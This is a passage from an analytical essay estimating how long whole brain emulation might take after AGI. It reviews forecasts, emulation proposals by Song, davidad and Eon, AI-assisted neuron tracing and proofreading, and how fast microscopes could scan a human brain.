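Slow laboratory work therefore produces a lag of a decade or more only if at least half of the programme is physical or the programme would otherwise last well beyond the 2040s. In every row, a fivefold speedup in the laboratory is enough to bring the lag under ten years.

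The 30% share is close to one real estimate. Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, expected a map of the mouse brain to take up to 17 years, of which imaging would take about five, or 29%. But this estimate covers only the map, and a working emulation also needs experiments on living neurons, which would raise the physical share.

### Doing the physical work in parallel

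People who expect a short lag reply that laboratories could do much of the physical work in parallel. Twelve times as many microscopes and robots could image a brain in one month instead of twelve. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* quotes Schons's doubts about AI and largely agrees with them, but applies them to the years before AGI. On this view, the only delays that matter after AGI are those that more equipment cannot shorten.

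Amodei's account of biology supports this reply, despite his exception for uploading. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers must repeat some experiments a certain number of times and each run takes time. But he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because many projects could run in parallel. The minimum time then depends on the longest sequence of experiments that each need the previous one's result.

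Neurons need up to three months to mature, so ten years of waiting would take a chain of 40 batches, each designed using the results of the last. The April 2026 schedule allows for four at most. Emulation seems likely to need more than four, since nobody has attempted it and the zebrafish researchers needed many attempts, but fewer than 40 if the project is well funded. A small laboratory that did not know which proteins mattered would have to stain for different sets one after another. A well-funded team could save years by trying them in a hundred mice at once, though this would waste a lot of mice and money.

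Parallel work helps less if researchers don't know what to try. If an emulation drifted into strange behaviour after a month, for example, they might need several rounds of experiments to find the cause, and each round might show only that the last explanation was wrong. Better reasoning would reduce the number of wrong explanations, but nobody knows by how much.

The forecasts are also weaker evidence for a long lag than they appear. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats expert timelines as assuming that AGI does not arrive. That is too strong for the neuroscientists, who were free to allow for AGI or ignore it, and their answers mean very different things in each case. If they ignored AGI and it arrives in 2030, their median leaves about 95 years of ordinary progress to go, which Amodei's tenfold compression would reduce to nine or ten years. If they allowed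 for AGI, their median forecast is that emulation would take most of a century even with AGI's help.

The Metaculus question about the five years after AGI avoids this problem because it is directly about the lag. Its 4.5% forecast is the clearest one against a schedule of one to three years. But someone who expected emulation six years after AGI could give the same answer as someone who expected it after sixty, so the figure offers little support for a lag of a decade or more.

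## The view that AI short of AGI could be enough

In both short and long estimates, the lag begins when AGI arrives. Some people think emulation need not wait for AGI, because existing AI can give researchers most of the help they need.

The idea that emulation could come first is much older than this reason for it. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Computers could then match the brain's processing power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Hanson suggested copying the brain's software instead. Programmers can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Copying a brain would likewise require knowing how small units such as synapses and cells behave, but not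 how they add up to a mind.

Hanson still held a similar view in 2016, when his book *The Age of Em* came out. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he thought emulations were "a good guess" for the cause of the next transition as large as farming or industry, some time in the next century. He now advises the emulation company Eon Systems, whose chief executive, Michael Andregg, thanked him in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). He evidently still takes emulation seriously, though his advisory role doesn't show that he expects it to arrive before AI. His original premise looks weaker now, because AI has advanced far faster than neuroscience. People who expect early emulation now tend to give the opposite reason, that AI has become good enough to help.

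### A human upload in five years

The boldest timetable came from Aurelia Song, who heads the brain-preservation company Nectome. In a talk at a Foresight Institute workshop, *AGI Risks & WBE Opportunities @ WBE Workshop 2023*, Song, who then went by Robert McIntyre, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. She suggested that transformers, the neural networks behind language models, could learn the structure of the brain just as they had learned the structure of language from enormous amounts of text. She thought researchers could scan a brain, including every synapse, within a year for less than $100 million, and wanted them to practise on simpler brains first.

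She also wanted the whole process to be "differentiable", so that when the finished model behaved wrongly, software could work out how much each earlier step had contributed to the error and adjust that step, as in neural network training. To handle learning, she proposed transformers that can draw on an unlimited amount of past material. Such an emulation could presumably keep new experiences in a running record, while its older memories stayed in the copied wiring.

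Song's five years run out in 2028. According to Januszewski and Jain, the largest brain map by number of neurons in September 2026 was of a male fruit fly, with 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many. Her cost estimate of $100 million also looks too low, because it is a thousandth of what Schons expects a human connectome to cost at today's equipment prices. At the scanning speeds in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, scanning a human brain in one year would take about 190,000 of today's electron microscopes, and $100 million would come to about $500 per microscope. Song may have had a much faster technique in mind, but no laboratory has yet used one on a whole mammal brain.

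Transformers have improved a great deal since 2023, but they still have too few brain recordings to learn from.

Song herself now sounds much more cautious. In *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive?*, she compares brain preservation to a San Diego project that began freezing animal cells in 1975, long before anyone could clone a mammal. She thinks scientists know enough to preserve a brain but not yet enough to do much with it. Replying to a reader's comment, Nectome calls revival in under 100 years a reasonable expectation and puts the chance of a mouse connectome within ten years at 90%.

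### Davidad's plan

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, offered a slower and much more detailed plan. He thought it might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* in November 2023.

The plan is meant to avoid recording a whole living human brain. Technicians would grow organoids, small clumps of human neurons, thin enough for a microscope to film every cell's activity. They would then slice up the same organoids and scan them in detail. AI would learn to predict the filmed activity from the scan alone. Once its predictions were good enough, researchers would scan a preserved human brain in the same way and use the trained AI to turn that scan into a running model.

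The dialogue ranks the tasks by how soon AI could speed them up. Tracing neurons came first, and deep learning had been doing that since about 2017. Next came modelling the activity of a nervous system from its wiring, then steering microscopes to collect more information from less light, and then designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare the tissue. Last came planning the mass production of microscopes and repairing them when they break down, which would take something close to a superintelligence able to manage a fleet of robots.

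People could run the factories themselves, so the plan does not strictly depend on AI that advanced, but they would need a lot of factories. Davidad's plan relies on expansion microscopy, which would swell a brain 11-fold in each direction, from 1,400 cubic centimetres to about 1.9 cubic metres. At the speed the dialogue assumes, imaging all of it would take about six million microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each.

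Powerful X-ray sources called synchrotrons might do the same job with 300 machines for about $3 billion. But X-rays can distinguish very few kinds of protein. Davidad thought an emulation would probably need the density of dozens of proteins in each neuron's membrane, and put the chance that this would block the project at about 70%. Researchers could try to get round the problem by staining for the proteins in samples from every brain region and training AI to infer them from the shapes of cells and synapses. They could then X-ray the whole brain and use the AI to fill in the proteins.

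Other participants worried more about how the team would find its mistakes. If a model did not match the living tissue, AI assistants could check the software, the scan and the experimental data at the same time, but they would find it much harder to notice that nobody had measured something important. A team could also keep adjusting a bad model until it fitted the data. Sandberg suggested a partial test: researchers would disguise a known artificial network as brain tissue, generate fake scans of it and see whether their methods recovered the original. This would reveal faults in the methods, but not a biological process that nobody had thought to include.

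Thiergart also discussed training a large transformer to predict brain activity directly, as a shortcut. She suspected that models of the GPT-4 or GPT-5 generation could do it, but doubted that anyone could collect enough good recordings. She also feared that such a model would behave like a brain in familiar situations but unpredictably in new ones. A commenter on a related post described a similar plan for mice, in which a neural network would learn to control a virtual mouse from video and sensor data. This would avoid most of the neuroscience, but the result would at first be only a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, and it might lack any memories the mouse had not acted on.

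By late 2026, the software parts of davidad's plan looked much easier than they had in 2023, but the physical parts had progressed less. Current staining methods fall just short of the dozens of proteins davidad wanted to mark. To meet the 2040 date, a ten-year scan would have to start by 2030 and use far more microscopes than manufacturers now make.

The most damaging objection was about learning. Davidad had argued that people react too quickly for chemicals to spread far through the brain, so quick thinking must depend on membranes and synapses. Readers answered that the most useful kinds of thinking take minutes, hours or weeks, and probably change the synapses along the way. Davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He had wanted uploads to work on making advanced AI safe, and he doubted that even uploads with working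 plasticity would be enough for that. This was partly why he was no longer pursuing the plan.

### Emulation as insurance against an AI slowdown

Carboncopies, a nonprofit foundation that promotes emulation, has argued that researchers should work on it now in case AI stalls. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected the effective computing power behind AI, which includes gains from better algorithms, to grow about ten-billion-fold in the 2020s. Even at its best, Moore's law delivered a 10- to 30-fold improvement per decade. Much of this growth can happen only once, because companies that have already spent $100 billion or $1 trillion on a computing cluster cannot spend much more. If AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, it might be a long way off.

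Koene argues that at this point it would be cheaper to hire human researchers than to keep scaling up AI. Developers would need new ideas, and some might have to come from the brain. He prefers whole-brain emulation to ordinary neuroscience because he thinks much of the brain's ability comes from different algorithms working together. Models built from scans of real circuits would also let researchers follow one thought from beginning to end and test what causes what.

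AI has not stalled so far, and the leading models of 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5. This progress makes emulation look less necessary as insurance against a stall, but it doesn't refute Koene's argument, because the spending limit that worries him is still several years away. Emulation would also be slow to arrive, since a slowdown in AI would remove much of the help that emulation researchers are counting on, and even Schons's central forecast for a human emulation is the late 2040s.

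Koene's argument doesn't require a finished emulation, since partial models might supply the missing ideas. But AI developers could use those ideas as soon as they appeared, so AGI might still arrive before anyone had emulated a human.

### Whether brain-like AI would come first

Steven Byrnes, who works on neuroscience and AI safety, thinks something like this is the main problem with trying to get emulation first. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he argues that Hanson's analogy with moving a program fails because researchers would have to understand the brain to copy it. They would then have its learning algorithms in a readable form, which other people could use to build new minds, such as ones with ten times as many cortical neurons and a drive to maximise a company's share price. If uploads arrived before brain-like AI, Byrnes expects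 the lead would last a couple of years at most.

One of his examples concerns breastfeeding. Every few minutes during suckling, certain neurons together release a burst of the hormone oxytocin, which makes milk flow. Researchers took decades to reproduce this pattern from the properties of the individual neurons, even though they knew exactly what they were trying to explain. In another example, an animal that feels sick avoids a food it ate hours earlier, because the taste set off chemical changes in its neurons that last for up to eight hours. Modellers who assumed that a neuron responds only to the last few seconds would find their data baffling.

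Hanson answers, in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, that evolution kept the brain's signals largely separate from the rest of the cell's chemistry so that they would be reliable. Artificial ears and eyes already work on this basis. That is encouraging, but an artificial ear only has to supply signals to a brain that can adapt to them. Hanson also allows up to a millennium for scientists to understand brain cells well enough to emulate them, so his argument doesn't show that emulation could arrive before AGI.

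*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay written after the 2025 survey, takes the objection further. It argues that any emulation project would first produce many partial successes, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, which AI developers could use long before a complete human emulation existed. The essay also warns that researchers who use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge would produce something less human and more like ordinary AI. Song's and davidad's proposals both rely on machine learning for this.

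The usual reply is that mapping a brain can be kept separate from understanding it. Byrnes himself supports mapping the human brain, which every route to emulation requires and which he considers the slow, expensive part. A map of the cortex mostly records what a brain has learned and reveals much less about how it learned. Researchers could therefore finish the map without helping AI developers much, and have it ready when other work led to an understanding of the brain.

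This seems right but incomplete, and some of the people doing the work hope it will help AI development. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, lists blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI among the possible benefits of a mouse connectome. Andregg names discovering evolution's "intelligence algorithms" as one of three uses for emulation. The separation also can't last, because a working emulation needs plasticity rules, which are probably what AI developers would find most useful. But if ordinary AI reaches AGI by the early 2030s without help from neuroscience, the objection will matter little for the order of events.

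### What Eon says about dates

When Eon announced its fruit fly model in March 2026, it gave no date for emulating a mouse or human brain, either in Andregg's post or in the more technical *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about early 2028. Asked when there would be a model of the full human connectome, Andregg said he couldn't "share too much right now", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross predicted "mind migration" to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, according to TBPN's interview summary, *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026).

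The most specific schedule is on *Upload the Human*, an undated page that looks like a draft of Eon's homepage and may not be official. It puts the first human uploads in "Year 2", for terminally ill patients and early adopters, at $7 million and four months per person. The price would fall to $100,000 by Year 6. It gives no date for the start of Year 1.

It does give Eon's scanning speed, which is one cubic millimetre of brain a month and rising. At that speed a mouse brain would take about 40 years. To scan one in two years, Eon would have to work about 20 times faster, and would still need time to trace the neurons and build the model. To scan a human brain in four months, it would have to work about 300,000 times faster than it does now. A 20-fold increase seems possible with enough money, but the page doesn't explain how the company would achieve the rest by Year 2.

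Even if Wissner-Gross is right, emulation might not come before AGI. His dates run from 2031 to 2036, and the Metaculus median for AGI is about 2033 or earlier. Andregg doesn't seem to be counting on emulation coming first. He writes that superintelligence is coming, and presents uploading as a way for people to keep up with it.

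## How far AI has cut the work of tracing neurons

People who disagree about the lag mostly differ on how much AI could speed up each part of the work. The evidence is best for tracing neurons, because laboratories have traced them with neural networks for more than a decade and have counted the mistakes that people still have to correct.

### How software traces a neuron

Tracing starts with a stack of greyscale images, one for each slice of brain, which software lines up. Each image shows tightly packed neurons in cross-section, separated by thin dark membranes. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to separate the neurons. A neural network estimates how likely neighbouring pixels are to belong to the same cell, and another program then groups the pixels that are likely to belong together into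 segments. Ideally, each segment would be one complete neuron.

Software that traces neurons often makes two kinds of error. An axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, can be so thin that one damaged slice causes a split error, in which the software treats the two halves as different cells. Where a membrane is faint, the software may make a merge error, joining two neurons into one. Programmers can reduce either kind by accepting more of the other. If they require higher scores before the software joins pixels, they get fewer merges but more splits.

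One tracing mistake can make a large part of a neuron's mapped wiring wrong. A split near the cell body can cut off an entire axon and all its synapses, while a merge gives one cell the connections of another.

### What correcting the mistakes used to cost

According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, 287 researchers and some volunteers spent about 33 person-years proofreading the map, or roughly half an hour per neuron. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of corrections at about three million, or around 20 per neuron.

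Mouse neurons need far more corrections. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports that proofreaders of the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex made over a million corrections to finish about 1,500 cells, or nearly 700 per neuron, even though many of the axons leave the sample before they end.

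The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. According to Schons, the charity expected to pay $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) gives a version of the estimate that includes another $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. On those figures, proofreading makes up 86% to 95% of the total.

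Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated that the proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. That is about three hours for each of 70 million neurons, far less than the 40 hours or more that Schons gives for a mouse neuron. The mix of cells probably explains part of the gap. Most of a mouse's neurons are small ones in the cerebellum, while proofreaders have mainly worked on large ones in the cortex.

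Cost estimates differ in the same way. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, ten times the full cost of reconstructing a neuron in recent small-animal projects. At that rate, proofreading 70 million neurons would cost $70 billion, more than three times Wellcome's highest figure.

### PATHFINDER

Google Research released an AI system called PATHFINDER in May 2025 to do much of this checking automatically. It first divides the images into fragments of neurons and works out several ways to join them. A neural network then scores whether each proposed neuron has a plausible shape. According to Schons, the network learned how real neurons branch and curve from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. Human proofreaders rely on similar knowledge. For example, they know that a traced neuron with two cell bodies almost certainly contains a merge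 error.

Google tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. From this, the developers calculated that people could proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed. This is a projection from a small sample, since nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at the same resolution as the block.

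A later result gives a way to check it. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, trained another AI model on 1,795 mouse axons and used it to generate millions of artificial ones. Human experts could not tell the artificial fragments from real ones. When they added the artificial axons to PATHFINDER's training data, its errors fell by 4.4%, which they say would save 157 person-years of proofreading in a whole mouse brain. If 4.4% of the proofreading takes 157 person-years, all of it would take about 3,600.

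Schons's figures give nearly the same answer. Schons puts PATHFINDER's proofreading speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 person-years to proofread.

Both totals are about 28 times lower than Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, not 84 times, so Google probably started from a more pessimistic estimate. At the $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year implied by Wellcome's figures, proofreading a mouse brain would now cost $250 million to $750 million. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise conclude that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging.

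The largest finished map is still only that of the male fruit fly. Several laboratories have imaged whole larval zebrafish brains, but proofreaders were still checking the tracings when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Januszewski and Rieger write that human checking is still the slowest step, and that reconstructing a whole mammal brain "remains far out of reach".

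### Neurons with barcodes

The nonprofit E11 Bio tries to make neurons easier to tell apart before software traces them. Its researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 protein tags. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, so the neuron fills up with its own combination of tags, or barcode. Eighteen tags allow 262,143 combinations. After the mouse dies, technicians expand the brain tissue, stain it for a few tags at a time and image it under a microscope to find out which tags each neuron has. Payne and colleagues compare the effect to adding colours to a black-and-white subway map.

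In the group's pilot study, software could follow a labelled neuron about eight times as far without an error as it could with a single colour. It could also reconnect an axon across a gap by matching the barcodes of fragments on either side, which matters because slices are often lost. Payne and colleagues say that nobody has yet traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions.

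But the barcodes missed many cells. Of the 298 cell bodies in the sample, 146 had at least one tag, and about 80% of those had a unique combination, so only about 40% of all the neurons had a barcode of their own. Duplicates would be more common in a larger sample. Park and colleagues estimate from simulations that only about half of 5,000 labelled cells would have a unique barcode. Duplicates do no harm if the two neurons are far apart, but they sometimes led the software to join neurons that lay close together.

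The pilot covered a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is about 50,000 times bigger. In December 2024, Payne planned to increase the volume and the variety of barcodes tenfold each year, reach a whole mouse brain within five years and cut the cost of a connectome at least 100-fold. Doubling the number of tags would allow billions of combinations.

Barcodes look much less promising for a human brain. Only living cells can make the tags, so a person would have to receive the viruses throughout the brain before death, and the method could never help with a brain already in storage. The tags also made up 18 of the 23 proteins stained in the pilot, and an emulation would need information about many of the brain's own proteins too. Better software for ordinary images therefore seems the more likely way to trace a human brain.

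### AI that proofreads

PATHFINDER leaves some errors for people to correct, and AI is beginning to help correct them too. For *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 decisions that expert proofreaders made in fly, zebrafish, mouse and human tissue. They trained a single network on the images and three-dimensional models of the neurons. It matched human accuracy at correcting splits and recognising merges, though recognising a merge is only the first step towards separating the two cells.

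On familiar kinds of tissue, the network's confidence also predicted its accuracy well, so a laboratory could accept its high-confidence decisions and send the rest to people. On unfamiliar tissue, the network was less accurate, and its confidence was a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

General-purpose AI does much worse. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 small images of coloured segments and asked whether two segments belonged to one neuron, or whether one segment should have been two. The models scored between 57% and 76%, where guessing would score 50%. Smaller open models did far better after training on past decisions, with the best reaching 95% on the first question and 91% on the second. When the researchers trained such models only on fly and mouse tissue and tested them on human tissue, the best scores fell to 83% and 77%.

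Newer general models may do better, but tracing doesn't seem to depend on them. Li and colleagues found that small specialised networks were about as accurate as the trained open models on familiar tissue, and cheaper to run. The small networks lack training data from more species and brain regions. Tracing therefore needs AGI less than almost any other part of emulation.

An accuracy of 95% is still too low for a whole brain. If AI had made the three million corrections to the fly map and got 5% of them wrong, it would have left 150,000 mistakes, or about one per neuron. In the mouse sample, the same error rate would leave about 35 mistakes per neuron. Experts also chose the places for the AI to check in these tests, whereas a real proofreading agent would have to search the whole brain for possible errors.

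Software also has to find the synapses and work out which neuron sends the signal and which receives it. People have to check this as well, and *SynAnno* (Lauenburg, Troidl and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool to help them. In Li and colleagues' tests on mouse synapses, the best trained open models were right about 94% of the time. That error rate would produce many mistakes across the hundreds of trillions of synapses in a human brain.

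### What a human brain would take

If proofreading a human neuron took 3.5 hours with 2023 methods, slightly more than Wellcome's estimate implies for a mouse neuron, proofreading all 86 billion in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours. An 80-fold cut would leave 3.8 billion hours, or 1.9 million person-years at 2,000 hours a year. That would take 100,000 proofreaders 19 years.

This is probably too optimistic. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's but about 2,400 times the volume, so there is about twice as much tissue to check per neuron. At the speed Schons gives for PATHFINDER, checking the 1,200 cubic centimetres of a human brain would take about 8.9 million person-years.

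| Whole-brain proofreading | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| By 2023 methods, from hours per neuron | 100,000 person-years | 150 million person-years |
| After an 80-fold cut | 1,250 person-years | 1.9 million person-years |
| From PATHFINDER's speed per volume | 3,700 person-years | 8.9 million person-years |

At $100,000 per person-year, the two lower estimates for a human come to $190 billion and $890 billion. To lower the cost to $1 billion, AI would have to reduce the remaining work by a further factor of 190 to 890. Starting from Schons's $1,000 per neuron gives a similar answer. An 80-fold cut would bring this to $12.50, which is close to the $10 per neuron needed for a billion-dollar mouse connectome but 1,250 times the one cent needed for a human connectome at the same total cost.

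PATHFINDER cut errors about tenfold in one step, so two or three more advances of that size might be enough. Or AI could do the remaining proofreading. If human neurons needed as many corrections as those in the mouse sample, a whole human brain would need about 60 trillion. PATHFINDER might avoid nine-tenths of them, and AI could make the remaining 6 trillion for about $6 billion, at a tenth of a cent each. A specialised network might cost much less per decision, but it would also have to examine many places where nothing was wrong.

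The original segmentation could then cost more than the proofreading. Payne's table lists $800 million for aligning and segmenting a mouse brain, which scales by number of neurons to about $1 trillion for a human brain. Payne expects newer methods to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper, but it would still cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The April 2026 schedule assumes that tracing would take almost no effort after superintelligence. That seems right about human labour but may underestimate the cost of computing.

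### How many errors an emulation could tolerate

Reconstructions of larger brains tend to have more errors per neuron, because the axons are longer. With one uncorrected error per metre of axon, about 1% of one-centimetre axons would contain an error, compared with about 10% of ten-centimetre axons. Larger brains also need many more slices, so there are more chances to lose or damage one. In the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, researchers had to divide the sample and reconstruct the parts separately because slices were missing.

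Nobody knows how many of these errors an emulation could tolerate. Existing connectomes are also imperfect. *Autoproof* (2025) describes checking an entire segmentation as intractable, so proofreaders aim for a certain level of completeness instead. A 2024 model based on the fly connectome still reproduced some of the activity that scientists recorded when real flies tasted sugar, but this was a fairly easy test because, according to Schons, the modellers had silenced most of the virtual brain.

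Living brains constantly gain and lose synapses, so a few missing small branches scattered across billions of neurons would probably do little harm. But tracing errors are unlikely to be so evenly scattered. They are more common in very thin axons and around damaged slices, and could remove most of one type of connection from a whole region. Merge errors may be worse, because they add connections that never existed.

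The tolerance also depends on the kind of emulation. Researchers making a generic emulation could repair a damaged region with wiring typical of the species. In a personal emulation, the same repair might replace the wiring that stores some of the individual's memories with somebody else's, or with an average of many people's.

Researchers could begin to measure how many errors an emulation can tolerate by adding errors to a finished fly connectome until the model no longer walked or groomed normally. But a model with fixed synapses would reveal little about how many errors it would take to disrupt learning.

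## How fast a human brain could be scanned

Even if AI could trace neurons perfectly and at no cost, it would still need images. Scanning a human brain in the two to four months allowed by the April 2026 schedule would require tens of thousands of microscopes of a kind nobody has built. Whether the schedule is realistic depends mostly on how much tissue one microscope can image in a year.

### What each kind of microscope shows

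For electron microscopy, technicians stain brain tissue with heavy metals that make the membranes stand out. The images are sharp enough to show every synapse, but they mostly show shape. Two synapses can look identical but respond differently to the same signal because they have different receptor proteins. Researchers can tag proteins for an electron microscope, but only one or two in each slice.

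Expansion microscopy gives up some sharpness in exchange for chemical information. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) describe a version called LICONN in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. They swelled mouse brain tissue about 16-fold in each direction with a series of gels and dyed almost all the protein in it. An ordinary light microscope could then distinguish features about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres in depth. They used further dyes in the same samples to mark proteins found at particular kinds of synapse.

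To test whether people could trace neurons in these images, the researchers had two people follow 37 stretches of axon without seeing a fluorescent marker that revealed the right path. They took one wrong turn in a total of 0.88 millimetres. One error is too few to estimate the true rate well, but some human axons are more than a hundred times as long as all 37 stretches together. In another test, an expert connected 93% of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses sit, to the right neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues rate LICONN's accuracy as comparable to that of the best electron microscopy.

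### Counting in microscope-years

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they average 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second after allowing for downtime and changes of sample. A mouse brain contains about 500 quadrillion voxels 10 nanometres wide, so at the higher speed one machine would need about 80 years to scan it, and 20 machines would need about four. A human brain is about 2,400 times bigger, so scanning one would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years, where a microscope-year is the amount of tissue one microscope images in a year of continuous work.

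The April 2026 schedule uses this figure but describes it as if 20 machines had already scanned a mouse brain in four years. Zanichelli and colleagues only calculated how long it would take.

Completed scans have been much slower. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) reports that a 61-beam machine took 326 days to image a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that speed, imaging a whole human brain would take about 1.05 million microscope-years. Part of the difference is that the scan used voxels about half the volume of those in the mouse calculation, but the machine still averaged only about 67 million voxels a second.

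Collins and colleagues also estimate 333,333 microscope-years for a newer and cheaper electron microscope, which seems to assume that the machine never stops. At the 65% uptime its developers expected, the total would be about 490,000. The 190,000 figure is therefore at the optimistic end for electron microscopy.

LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope could image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Collins and colleagues calculated almost the same result for the same method.

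The schedule uses a much lower figure of 16,000, on the assumption that technicians could pair LICONN's samples with optics as fast as those of ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope that collects voxels 56 times faster. A light-sheet microscope illuminates a thin plane of tissue and photographs the whole plane at once.

Nobody has shown that this pairing works, and Collins and colleagues consider ExA-SPIM too coarse for tracing. Its voxels are at least 1,000 nanometres wide, so even 24-fold expansion would give an effective width of about 42 nanometres, and they think about 13 is needed. Reaching that would mean expanding the tissue nearly 80-fold, about twice as much as advanced methods now achieve. A different microscope might avoid the problem, but ExA-SPIM is fast largely because it images a wide area at once, and lenses with a wide view usually show less detail.

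Another technique, VIPS, makes a figure near 16,000 more believable. It images a layer of expanded tissue, dissolves that layer with ultraviolet light, and moves on to the next. Its developers imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb in ten days, which works out to about 700 million voxels a second, roughly 40 times LICONN's speed. They had expanded the tissue only twofold, too little to reconstruct some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues calculate that with 4.5-fold expansion, VIPS could image a human brain in 11,363 microscope-years. However, technicians presumably could not stain a layer for more proteins once it had dissolved.

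| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electron, 91 beams | 190,000 | Machine's estimated average speed |
| Electron, 61 beams | 1,050,000 | Completed scan of 1 mm³ |
| Electron, newer single-beam design | 333,000 to 490,000 | Developers' projection |
| Expansion, LICONN as published | 900,000 | Completed scan of 0.001 mm³ |
| Expansion, LICONN with faster optics | 16,000 | Untested combination |
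| Expansion, VIPS with 4.5-fold swelling | 11,000 | Untested combination |

Collins and colleagues also considered two other light-sheet microscopes, which would need 373,000 and 545,000 microscope-years. Expansion microscopy is therefore far from guaranteed to be fast, even if the samples work perfectly.

### Trading equipment for time

A scan that takes 16,000 microscope-years would need 16,000 microscopes to finish in one year, or 64,000 to finish in three months. At LICONN's published speed, 64,000 microscopes would take 14 years. The schedule's two to four months therefore requires a faster microscope as well as a lot of money.

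Extra stains would add to the microscope time. Technicians can mark four to six proteins in one pass, so marking 20 would take four or five passes. If each pass covered the whole brain at full resolution, the scan would take 64,000 to 80,000 microscope-years instead of 16,000.

Adding microscopes would not shorten the chemical preparation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a protocol that takes four to five days from fixing the tissue to the final image. The schedule allows at least several weeks for a human brain but gives no breakdown of that time.

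Even that may be too short. Published protocols typically use slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick, but the schedule assumes blocks one millimetre thick. The time a chemical needs to diffuse through tissue rises roughly with the square of the thickness, so a soak that takes four hours in a published protocol could take more than a month. Technicians could cut thinner slices, but they would have 15 to 20 times as many pieces to handle.

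Collins and colleagues say there is no proper method yet for cutting brain tissue either before or after expansion. If the brain were cut into one-millimetre blocks, a ten-centimetre axon would cross about 100 cuts, and software would have to match the severed ends at each one. Electron microscopy needs far more cuts, though machines already make them automatically. Collins and colleagues estimate that 200 of these machines would take more than 11 years to slice a human brain, so a one-year scan would need about 2,300.

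The calculations behind the schedule also contain two mistakes, one that makes the plan look easier than it is and one that makes it look harder. They allow 6.5 hours to image each cubic-millimetre block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of a block. With optics 56 times faster, a block would take about five days. The calculations also assume each expanded block is 16 centimetres wide, but a one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold is only 16 millimetres wide, so the gels would take up about a thousandth of the space allowed for them.

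### Why the cost estimates differ

In the schedule, the estimated cost of scanning a human brain is about $4 billion, while Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome. Neither figure includes much human proofreading, since both authors expect software to do most of the checking.

Schons estimates the cost of the first human connectome by multiplying the cost of a first mouse connectome, a few hundred million dollars, by 1,000. The estimate uses current prices for microscopes, storage and other needs. Later human connectomes would cost tens of billions, because the microscopes would already be paid for. The $4 billion figure is roughly the price of 16,000 ExA-SPIM microscopes at up to $250,000 each, and excludes tissue processing and storage.

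Most of the difference comes from the untested 56-fold increase in speed. At LICONN's published speed, the microscopes needed to scan a human brain would cost about $68 billion, not far from Schons's total, if each cost $300,000 and lasted four years. If VIPS worked as Collins and colleagues hope, enough microscopes for a one-year scan would cost about $3.4 billion at the same price each. The lower estimate is therefore reasonable for the microscopes alone, if fast expansion microscopy works.

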